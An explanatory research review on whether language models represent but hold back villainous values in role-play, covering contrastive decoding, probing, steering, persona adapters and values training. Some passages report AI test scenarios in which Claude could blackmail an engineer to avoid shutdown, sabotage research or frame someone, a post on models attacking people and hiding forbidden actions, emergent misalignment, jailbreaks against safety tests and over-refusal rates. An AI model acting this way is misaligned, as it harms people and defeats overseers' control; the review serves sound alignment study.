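Preference tuning may have weakened Olmo's villains by removing the model's representation of what such characters want, or by making the model write something milder even though it still represents this. Either explanation could apply to any character whose values don't come through in a model's portrayal. The evidence mostly favours the second, that models represent the values but hold them back. It is less clear what holds them back, and whether a model could write a convincing schemer without that restraint.

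### What each explanation predicts

Suppose Watson asks Moriarty where Holmes is, and the model has Moriarty tell him. If the values are missing, the model lacks the information that a man with Moriarty's aims would keep quiet. It should also choose badly from a list of possible replies. Deleting the Goal field from the profile should barely change what it writes, and its internal activity should be nearly the same for a ruthless character as for a kind one. Developers would have to train it on more characters like Moriarty.

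If the values are held back, the model should recognise the right reply even though it doesn't write it. Deleting the Goal field should make Moriarty even milder, and giving the field more weight should make him more faithful without any further training.

Huang and colleagues found that models do well at recognising which actions match named values. A model that recognises a good scheme but can't invent one lacks a skill, even though it understands the value.

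A model can also hold values back through suppression, where a trained habit such as courtesy outweighs the values in the profile, or through neglect, where the model draws too little on that part of the profile as it writes. Suppression calls for changes to the training, but a better prompt might be enough to correct neglect.

### Giving the immoral fields more weight

Jun and colleagues tested the effect of giving immoral fields more weight in the revision of their study. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Their method, field-aware contrastive decoding, calculates the scores twice, once with the full profile and once with a reduced profile that leaves out the immoral fields. It then adds the difference to the original scores:

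z = z_full + a × (z_full − z_reduced).

Here z_full is a token's score under the full profile, z_reduced is its score under the reduced one, and a sets the strength of the correction. Jun and colleagues set a to 1.

Moriarty's reduced profile loses his criminal goal but keeps his emotional control. For some villains, this filtering would leave almost nothing. If fewer than six fields remain, not counting personal details, the method adds fields that had seemed to make little difference in the scene test, such as extraversion, relationships and skills, so that the profile still describes a person.

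Suppose the model is choosing between a scheming reply and a mild one. In practice the method works token by token, but the arithmetic is the same:

| | Score of scheming reply | Score of mild reply | Probability of scheming reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| Reduced profile | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive decoding | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |

The new score for the scheming reply is 1.0 + (1.0 − 0.0), or 2.0. For the mild reply it is 2.0 + (2.0 − 2.5), or 1.5. The probability of the scheming reply is then exp(2.0) / [exp(2.0) + exp(1.5)], which is 0.62.

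The first two rows show that the immoral fields already move this imaginary model towards scheming, from 0.08 to 0.27, but not enough to make the scheming reply score highest. Contrastive decoding applies the same shift again. If the model always chooses the highest-scoring option, as in the January tests, Moriarty goes from always giving the mild reply to always giving the scheming one.

The method can only strengthen an effect that the fields already have. If the fields had no effect on a model's output, the two sets of scores would be equal and the formula would change nothing. The formula would make the portrayal of the villain worse if the fields affected the output in the wrong way, because it would amplify that error.

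Character Fidelity for immoral characters rose without retraining, from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral-Small. Both models must therefore already have been responding to the immoral fields in roughly the right direction. This is the most direct evidence that models hold immoral content back.

The gain of 8 to 9 points is slightly larger than the 6.43 points that Olmo's immoral scenes lost in preference tuning. Under the CoSER formula, this gain corresponds to about 1.7 points of severity. The overall gap between moral and immoral characters narrowed but remained. Even with the extra weight on their immoral fields, the portrayals of villains had many flaws, some of which may come from the model's lack of skill.

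It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from values and goals. The method removes immoral fields of any kind, so it can boost a cruel manner towards friends as much as a criminal ambition. The result therefore shows that models underuse immoral content, but does not show that they underuse values. Removing and then amplifying a harmless goal, such as Watson's wish to protect Holmes, would test whether models underuse goals in general.

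In Qwen3-8B, scores for moral characters rose too, so part of the gain may not be specific to immoral characters. Many moral characters have a few immoral entries in their profiles, and amplifying those entries may have made the characters more distinctive. The same model plays everyone in a scene, so a moral character may also have come across better opposite a more credible villain.

The effect of the immoral fields could also be fairly shallow. A profile that mentions a criminal empire makes words about crime and threats more likely, and a critic may score those words highly even if the model doesn't represent Moriarty's reasons for keeping quiet. Yi and colleagues found villains who shouted when they should have schemed, and extra weight on the immoral fields might produce more of them. Contrastive decoding would help with both suppression and neglect, since it strengthens the fields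 regardless of why they were weak.

### Attention to each part of the profile

The January version of the study offered evidence of neglect. When a language model computes its next token, it takes in information from the earlier tokens, in proportions called attention weights. A long field collects more attention simply because it has more tokens. Jun and colleagues corrected for this with a measure called attention lift:

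lift = (share of attention the field receives) / (share of the text it takes up).

If Moriarty's Goal field takes up 10% of the text and receives 5% of the attention, its lift is 0.5. A lift above 1 means the field's share of the attention is larger than its share of the text.

Jun and colleagues measured lift in Qwen3-8B as it played 18-turn scenes, then calculated each group of fields' share of the profile's total. Personal attributes and personality traits each accounted for more than 30%, while relationships, motivations and abilities each accounted for around 10%. They suggested that the low-attention fields do less to counteract the model's bias towards agreeable and harmless answers.

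The order of the profile could explain this pattern. The two groups that received the most attention, personal attributes and personality traits, come first in the template, followed by relationships, motivations and abilities. Language models often attend heavily to the beginning of a text, whatever it contains. Shuffling the fields would show whether the low figure for motivations depends on their content.

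The attention pattern also fits the role-play scores poorly. Relationships received little attention but made little difference in the January scenes. Agreeableness and Conscientiousness showed clear gaps in interviews, even though they are in the high-attention group. A hero's goals also appear in the same place in the profile as a villain's, so low attention to that section can't by itself explain why models play heroes better.

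Even without these problems, attention would be weak evidence of cause. Attention weights show which tokens the model draws on, but not how the information changes the output. A model may process the Goal field when it first reads the profile and carry the result forward in later tokens' activations, without attending much to the field again. The measure also averages over attention heads, the parallel units that each distribute attention in their own way. If a few heads are mainly responsible for keeping the model in character, averaging could obscure their effect. The revision uses attention only to compare famous characters with invented ones.

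A better test would be to change the model's attention to the Goal field and check whether the portrayal improves. Contrastive decoding comes closer to this because it changes the profile's influence, and we can observe the result.

Newer models also seem to neglect harmless preferences. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of a persona. In one task, the persona distrusts social media and the agent has to choose apps for the home screen of a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the task but chose photo-sharing apps and apps with public feeds. Models this capable must be able to infer that someone who distrusts social media would not want these apps, and no safety rule calls for installing them.

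The paper finds that how well a model keeps to a persona is largely independent of how well it does the task. It attributes this to ordinary training, which rewards models for solving problems as well as they can, whereas a persona may have limited knowledge or odd tastes. In the home-screen failure, a habit of choosing popular apps could have suppressed the persona's preference, or the agent could have neglected the preference because the task didn't mention it. The researchers could check whether the agent had instead misunderstood the persona by asking it beforehand which apps the persona would refuse.

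### Where models encode traits and ethics

If a model lacked a character's values, its activations should contain little trace of them. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used 14 personas: five for the Big Five traits, four for political views and five for ethical theories (virtue ethics, deontology, utilitarianism, cultural relativism and moral nihilism). Each persona had 300 statements that it would agree with and 300 that it wouldn't. For example, the extraverted persona wouldn't agree with "I am quiet and don't socialize much."

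As the models read the statements, the researchers recorded the last token's activations in each of the 32 layers. The activations for matching and non-matching statements differed most in the final third of the layers. The researchers then examined the last layer of Llama-3-8B, where each token's activations consist of 4,096 numbers, and searched for those that best marked each persona.

| Group | Shared by every persona in the group | Unique to a single persona |
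|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 719 (17.6%) | 15 to 57 |
| Politics | 386 (9.4%) | 84 to 227 |
| Personality | 312 (7.6%) | 62 to 209 |

By this measure, Llama encodes ethical personas less distinctly than personality traits. The ethical personas all share more than twice as many numbers as the personality personas do, and fewer numbers are specific to one persona. Cintas and colleagues suggest that this overlap could make it difficult to adjust one ethical persona without affecting the others.

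Some of the overlap is to be expected because all five ethical theories are about right and wrong, whereas extraversion and neuroticism are about different things, sociability and worry. Statements about the same subject should produce some of the same activity, just as five recipes would.

Despite the overlap, Llama's activations distinguished a utilitarian from a deontologist about as well as they distinguished an extravert from an agreeable person. In a further test, the researchers tried to pick out one persona's statements from those of the others in its group. Averaged over five personas in each group, precision (the share of selected statements that belonged to the persona) was 0.69 for ethics and 0.58 for personality. Recall (the share of the persona's statements that the method found) was 0.76 for ethics and 0.85 for personality.

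On the simpler task of separating statements a persona would agree with from statements it would reject, precision averaged 0.82 for ethics and 0.98 for personality. The gap may mean that the model encodes ethical positions less clearly, or only that the ethical statements were subtler. It is easier to see that a quiet person isn't extraverted than to decide whether a remark about duty fits virtue ethics.

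These results provide little evidence about villains, because the study compared ethical theories rather than good and bad morals. A utilitarian and a deontologist may both be decent people. The persona closest to a villain, the moral nihilist, denies that anything is right or wrong. It was one of the easiest to tell from the others in its group, with a precision of 0.96. The models also read isolated statements written by another language model, rather than playing characters. Cintas and colleagues caution that their method finds correlations, so the numbers they identified may not affect what the model writes.

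### How separate the moral concepts are

Another way to compare moral values and goals with personality traits is to look for directions that represent them in a model's activations. Moving along a direction for extraversion, for example, would shift the activations from those typical of a shy character to those typical of an outgoing one. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case moving along one doesn't change the position along the other.

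*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) looked for such directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered questions as characters with known Big Five scores, and the researchers used linear regression to predict the scores from its activations. The five resulting directions were roughly at right angles to each other and separated adjectives for the high and low ends of a trait most clearly in the middle to late layers.

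Moral concepts overlap slightly more. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones, with one probe for each of six moral foundations (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts built in the same way.

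So the moral concepts overlap, but they are far from forming one general sense that morality is involved. The models were base versions of OLMo with up to 7 billion parameters, so safety tuning can't have caused the overlap, which also appeared early in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the overlap could partly reflect emotional content, and each probe learned its direction from only 32 pairs of sentences.

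*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It derived a direction for each of five moral foundations from short scenarios, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral theme. In all seven base models, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the rest.

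The scores sometimes separated relevant posts from irrelevant ones only slightly. One measure is the chance that a relevant post scores higher than an irrelevant one, which would be 0.5 with guessing. The researchers report only that it exceeded 0.55 in every case. The labels also describe whole posts, which may touch on a moral theme only briefly, so a weak result is not surprising.

The moral directions already existed before later training, which changed them. In Llama-3.1-8B, this training made care more distinct, while in Qwen2.5-7B it made all five foundations less distinct. If safety tuning simply erased or blurred moral concepts, its effects would probably be more consistent.

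Loyalty had the weakest separation of any foundation in the base models, and Yi and colleagues found loyal characters among the hardest to portray. The two results may be unrelated, but they are consistent with models representing some values less well than others.

These studies suggest that models encode ethics slightly less distinctly than personality. The difference seems too small to mean that the values are missing, though no study has measured ethics and personality with the same method in the same role-play. A model can also represent that a sentence is about harm without representing that Moriarty is indifferent to that harm. It needs the second kind of information to portray him, and these studies didn't probe for it.

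### Changing a persona from inside the model

Researchers can test whether a direction matters by changing the activations and watching what the model writes, a method known as steering. Chen and colleagues introduced a widely used version in 2025, called persona vectors. It uses five pairs of prompts, one asking for a trait and the other for its absence, and 20 questions that tend to bring the trait out. The model answers every question under all ten prompts, which gives 200 answers. The persona vector is

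v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it).

Researchers add αv to the model's activations while it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues used this method to find which parts of a model produce a persona. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), they tested six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three attention heads in one layer contributed most to all six. Llama-3.1-8B also had three such heads. When the researchers switched off Qwen's main heads in that layer and two other layers, the personas faded even though the prompt still contained the persona instructions. The model's fluency and general knowledge hardly changed. Switching off random heads did not make the personas fade in this way.

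An evil persona thus seems to depend on many of the same internal mechanisms as a humorous one. This is evidence that models can represent bad characters. It also makes it less likely that models sharply separate traits from values internally, though the study included no persona defined by an ordinary value such as tradition or achievement.

The overlap wasn't complete. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened harmful personas by steering only these heads, they sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction-following more than when they steered elsewhere. They concluded that harmful responses involve more than style. In two larger models, similar heads were spread over several layers.

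The "evil" persona is also crude. Its prompt asks for general malice, and a judge rates how strongly the answer expresses it, so a model could score well by ranting. The vector might therefore capture an evil manner without the patience, secrecy and indifference that make Moriarty dangerous.

Steering also has practical limits. Strong steering made the text incoherent, and this happened sooner when the researchers strengthened an unusual persona than when they suppressed it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steering along the trait directions changed questionnaire answers, but other text in the prompt easily overrode this effect.

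Steering works on ordinary values as well. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along five moral directions, and in 68 of the 70 combinations the answers to a moral questionnaire moved steadily in the expected direction. The instruction-tuned Qwen models responded to steering between a quarter and a half as strongly as their base versions, while instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B responded more than three times as strongly as its base version. Later training may therefore weaken the influence of moral concepts in some models, but not in all.

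*BACH-V* (2026) suggests how a model could understand a value and still give it too little weight. Steering models along directions for particular human values changed their judgements about concrete cases but not about the abstract values themselves. *BACH-V* proposes that abstract concepts act as stable anchors, or that they lie in a region where steering has little effect. In either case, a model's explanation of ambition could stay the same while ambition's influence on its choices rises or falls, which would match a character who can explain his values but doesn't act on them.

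A model's default assistant persona could hold values back. Lu and colleagues found that steering models slightly away from the assistant made them more likely to fully take on 50 roles that resemble it, such as lawyer and researcher, as it had with their economist. The models could already play these roles fully, but the default persona kept them from doing so.

When Lu and colleagues ran role-play transcripts from Gemma 2 27B through its base version, the main differences between the roles were nearly identical in the two models. The base model only read the transcripts, so this doesn't show that it could have written them.

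However, the 50 roles were harmless, and the questions were mostly about identity, such as the character's name. The results show that the default can hold back a whole persona, including its harmless parts, but not that it holds back values more than traits. Under stronger steering, the models drifted into a mystical or theatrical style whatever role the prompt had given them, so increasing the steering didn't keep making the characters more faithful.

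## Training traits and values into a model

Training a character into a model's weights avoids one weakness of prompting, which is that a prompt has to override habits the model learned over long training. Researchers have trained both traits and values into models with some success. Small additions to the weights can raise or lower any of the Big Five traits. Trained values can carry over to new situations, but this depends heavily on what the training examples contain. It is unclear whether values are harder to train than traits, because most studies cover only one of the two and test it in their own way.

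### Traits as adjustable weights

*Persona Cartography* (2026) describes ten small additions to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. The training adapts a method from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a "constitution", a short first-person description of someone who is, say, very extraverted but average on the other four traits. A larger model answers a set of prompts twice, once in keeping with the description and once contrary to it, and DPO trains Llama towards the answers that fit the description. Finally, Llama writes about its new character and talks to itself, and SFT trains it on this text.

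In the original method, the rejected answers came from the smaller model, so training taught it the larger model's prose style along with the trait. Taking both the preferred and rejected answers from the larger model should remove most of the difference in style, and the researchers found that it made the effects on different traits easier to separate.

Each addition is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). A typical weight matrix W in Llama has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter ΔW has the same shape, but it is the product of a matrix with 64 columns and one with 64 rows, so it takes only about 524,000 numbers to specify. A user can then combine adapters by simple addition:

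new weights = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

The scale s sets the strength of each adapter. At a scale of 1, an adapter has the effect it had in training, and at −1 it should have the opposite effect. Reproducing Moriarty's temperament would require the neuroticism and agreeableness adapters, both at negative scales.

An LLM judge rated the traits in the model's writing, and the model also took the multiple-choice personality test TRAIT. Each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other trait. When the adapters for low conscientiousness and high extraversion were added together, the model was about as careless as with the first alone and about as outgoing as with the second alone. Inverting the adapter for high neuroticism had much the same effect as using the adapter for low neuroticism.

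Training can evidently make a model write more carelessly, which a short prompt largely failed to do with GPT-4o. But the adapters had no target level, so the result shows that training can change a trait, not that it can faithfully reproduce a particular profile.

Trained-in traits may also last longer than prompted ones. In 15-turn conversations, a prompt for low openness lost its effect, while an adapter for low openness kept the trait steady. The test was small, with 20 conversations for each method.

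The adapters have side effects. A control adapter still changed the model's behaviour, even though its training constitution required no variation on any of the five traits. When a user wrongly corrected Llama, the model apologised nearly as often with the control as with the adapter for high agreeableness, so some apparent effects of a trait come from the training procedure itself. Large scales also damage general ability. With five adapters at once, scores on the knowledge test MMLU were much more likely to fall when the scales added up to more than about 2.

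The method worked only partly on a model trained entirely on text from before 1930. When asked how to resist returning to a distracting habit, this model normally recommended hunting, fishing or study. With the adapter for low conscientiousness at a scale of 1.5, it produced a long complaint about being disturbed, and at a scale of 2 its whole answer was "by not going back." The most thorough tests used only Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the evidence for the other modern models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, comes from multiple-choice answers rather than free writing.

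### Values that carry over

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution that sets out how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training make Claude act on these values in situations it hasn't met before. They used fictional dilemmas that give the model a reason to misbehave. In one, an engineer is about to shut Claude down, and Claude could blackmail him because it has learned that he is having an affair.

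The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
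| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training a model on thousands of examples of good conduct made surprisingly little difference until the answers also explained the conduct. In the advice data, the user, rather than the model, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model only has to give good advice. Training on this data matched the best result with far less text. It also led to better behaviour in a separate, broader audit, whereas training on dilemmas similar to those in the test had improved test scores without reducing misconduct in the audit.

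The two kinds of data differed in quality as well as in similarity to the test, so the results don't establish that training works best when it is unlike the test. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. The quality of the explanations therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of situation.

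Values may differ from traits in how clearly training examples show them. An outgoing manner is visible in nearly every training example, but one action can fit several values. If Watson refuses to tell a visitor where Holmes is, he may be loyal, frightened or rude, and a model trained on the refusal alone could learn any of these. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this ambiguity. They trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

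Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents, using texts about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves well. None were written to resemble the tests, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less success. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In realistic chats and agent tasks, the model acted much the same whether its training documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The two studies used different documents, models and later training, so either result may be the exception.

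In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports the methods that worked best after many attempts and includes a clear example of one with a narrow effect. Lindsey's post also mentions later failures, including attacks by Claude and other models on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

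Reinforcement learning can also instill values that carry over to tasks outside the training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on 15 "beneficial traits", many of which, such as truthfulness and fairness, are closer to values than to the Big Five. Data for these traits made up only 5% of the training, and a comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training instead. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests, though only 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. Its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In a second experiment, the trait data concerned only health, yet the model improved on 17 tests of other subjects, including deception and cheating in programming tasks.

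Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect their training data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

Jagadeesh and colleagues report that their model resisted prompts meant to make it harmful but could still be steered towards good behaviour. Developers want this in an assistant, but if the resistance extends to fiction, this kind of training would not affect how well the model plays Watson but would make a villain like Moriarty harder to play.

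### Making a model safer by training its personality

Since agreeableness and conscientiousness overlap with morality, training a model's personality might also change how it handles harmful requests. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, using 66 statements from personality questionnaires about agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. None of the statements explicitly mentions a harmful request. In the main version, the model is given only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and trained to answer that it doesn't agree.

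The training makes this answer hard to dislodge. Let x be the statement, y the correct answer and h(x) the model's activations as it reads the statement. The method looks for weights that achieve

min over weights of [max over δ of loss(y | h(x) + δ)], with the size of δ at most 6.

The inner step searches for the small change δ to the activations that most strongly pushes the model to agree that it insults people. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees despite δ. Each round has 16 search steps and 4 weight updates. The researchers stopped after 30 rounds because the model's general ability then began to decline.

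Qwen3-8B then gave harmful answers to almost none of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, even when the requests used any of five methods for getting around safeguards. The usual version of this training needs 75 times as many examples, all about harmful requests. In Llama-3-8B, the personality statements also reduced harmful answers, but the usual version worked slightly better against some attacks.

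The model may have partly learned just to disagree or refuse, since every correct answer in the main version is a disagreement. After training, Qwen refused 66% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, up from 53%. Merzouk and colleagues point out that the usual training raised this figure to 99%, so a general habit of refusing can't be the whole explanation. But their main tests cover safety and general ability, so they don't show whether the model became kinder or more careful in ordinary conversation.

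*Persona Cartography* supports the link between personality and safety. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. Raising it made the model safer against attempts to defeat its safeguards but, again, also made it refuse more harmless requests. Adding high conscientiousness largely removed that side effect. The constitution for agreeableness included altruism, so training this trait partly meant training a value.

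### When training damages every persona

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether emergent misalignment also damages a model's ability to play characters. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and separate copies of those models on secure code. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to eight open questions from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well-intentioned they were) and for coherence.

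| Model | Alignment, original | Alignment, secure code | Alignment, insecure code | Coherence, original | Coherence, secure code | Coherence, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

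GPT-4o gives the cleanest comparison, because it stayed coherent. In Qwen3-235B, even secure code did serious damage to coherence.

The models then answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in character, following the procedure of Costa's earlier study with Alves and Vicente. After training on insecure code, the personas gave much more extreme answers. To measure the change, the researchers compared how often each rating r occurred before training, P(r), and after it, Q(r), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

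D = sum over r of P(r) × log₂ [P(r) / Q(r)].

If a model once split its answers evenly between two ratings and now gives one of them 90% of the time, D is about 0.74 bits. If its answers haven't changed, D is 0. D averaged 2.03 bits for insecure code and 0.57 for secure code.

Robustness, the consistency of a persona's repeated answers, fell by between 66% and 88% depending on the model. The average fall was 75%, so the variation in a persona's answers roughly quadrupled. Training on secure code also reduced robustness, by 60% on average, which means that much of the instability has nothing to do with harmful content. Susceptibility, the difference between personas, rose by between 37% and 112%. This increase can come simply from exaggeration, as when two personas that used to rate loyalty at 2 and 4 now rate it at 0 and 5. It is therefore weaker evidence than usual that a model distinguishes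 its personas better.

Costa and Vicente repeated the test on GPT-4o with a Big Five questionnaire, so morals and personality can be compared in the same personas after the same training.

| GPT-4o | Moral questionnaire | Big Five questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme answers, original | 19% | 29.8% |
| Extreme answers, secure code | 48% | 27.1% |
| Extreme answers, insecure code | 73% | 60.4% |
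| Extra loss of robustness from insecure code | 25.7 points | 20.2 points |

The share of extreme moral answers was 25 points higher after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and the share of extreme personality answers was 33 points higher. Insecure code also reduced robustness more than secure code did, and this extra loss was slightly larger for morals. Harmful training therefore damaged both about equally. The one clear difference is that secure code made only the moral answers more extreme, which may mean that moral judgements are easier to disturb by accident. However, these results come from one model, and the moral and personality questionnaires use different scales.

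The damage wasn't a general loss of ability, since none of the four models did detectably worse on MMLU after training on insecure code, and GPT-4o still answered every question correctly on a simple task of looking up numbers in a table. The trained models also didn't simply respond like villains. The original models rated care and fairness lower when they played a toxic character, but most of the models trained on insecure code rated these and the other moral foundations highly when they had no persona. Becoming harmful in this way doesn't necessarily make a model better at playing a villain such as Moriarty.

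The size of the effect depends on the training. Training two Qwen models on bad medical, financial and sports advice raised their susceptibility by only 4% to 16%, but the researchers also used gentler training settings for these data.

### Traits and values trained by the same method

Maiya and colleagues came closest to training traits and values in the same way and testing them on the same scale. They trained 11 personas into each of three small models. Most of the personas are defined mainly by their manner, such as sarcastic, nonchalant or poetic. Three concern values: one puts the flourishing of humanity first, one loves all living beings, and one is a saboteur who hides malice in helpful advice.

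To test the result, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, then had an LLM judge work out the choice from its answer. The pairs came from a list of about 150 words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". From 25,000 answers, they gave every trait an Elo score, a rating system best known from chess. In the usual version, the chance that a model prefers trait A to trait B is

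1 / [1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)],

so a lead of 200 points means that it chooses A about 76% of the time.

Training changed these preferences for all three value-laden personas. The saboteur became more argumentative and less remorseful. Of the two benevolent personas, the first came across as more concerned with ethics and less inclined to flatter, and the second as gentler and more contemplative. Across all the personas, the average rank correlation between the three models' preferences rose from 0.44 to 0.87, so the models became more alike when they learned the same character.

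These results show that the same method can train both values and styles of interaction into a model, but the test mainly measures style. Its words describe styles of interaction, so it detects a value only through the style that comes with it. When a user asked where to buy steroids, five trained versions of Llama all declined, each in a different style. A model could sound devoted to humanity and still make the same choices as before training. *Teaching Claude Why* has the opposite limitation, because it measures Claude's choices but not whether its style changed.

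Scores from the other studies can't be converted into one another either, since a fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% has no equivalent on a judge's scale for extraversion. It is more useful to compare how much the tests differed from the training, and they differed more for values. The trait adapters learned from questions such as how to stop missing deadlines and were scored on questions such as where to start with a messy desk. Claude learned from giving advice and then had to decide whether to blackmail someone. Traits can carry over too. In one of the few tests of a trait in a situation unlike the training, lowering neuroticism made Gemma-3-27B less frustrated by problems it couldn't solve. Nobody has yet trained a careless persona and a tradition-minded one in the same way, then given both a decision that their training didn't cover.
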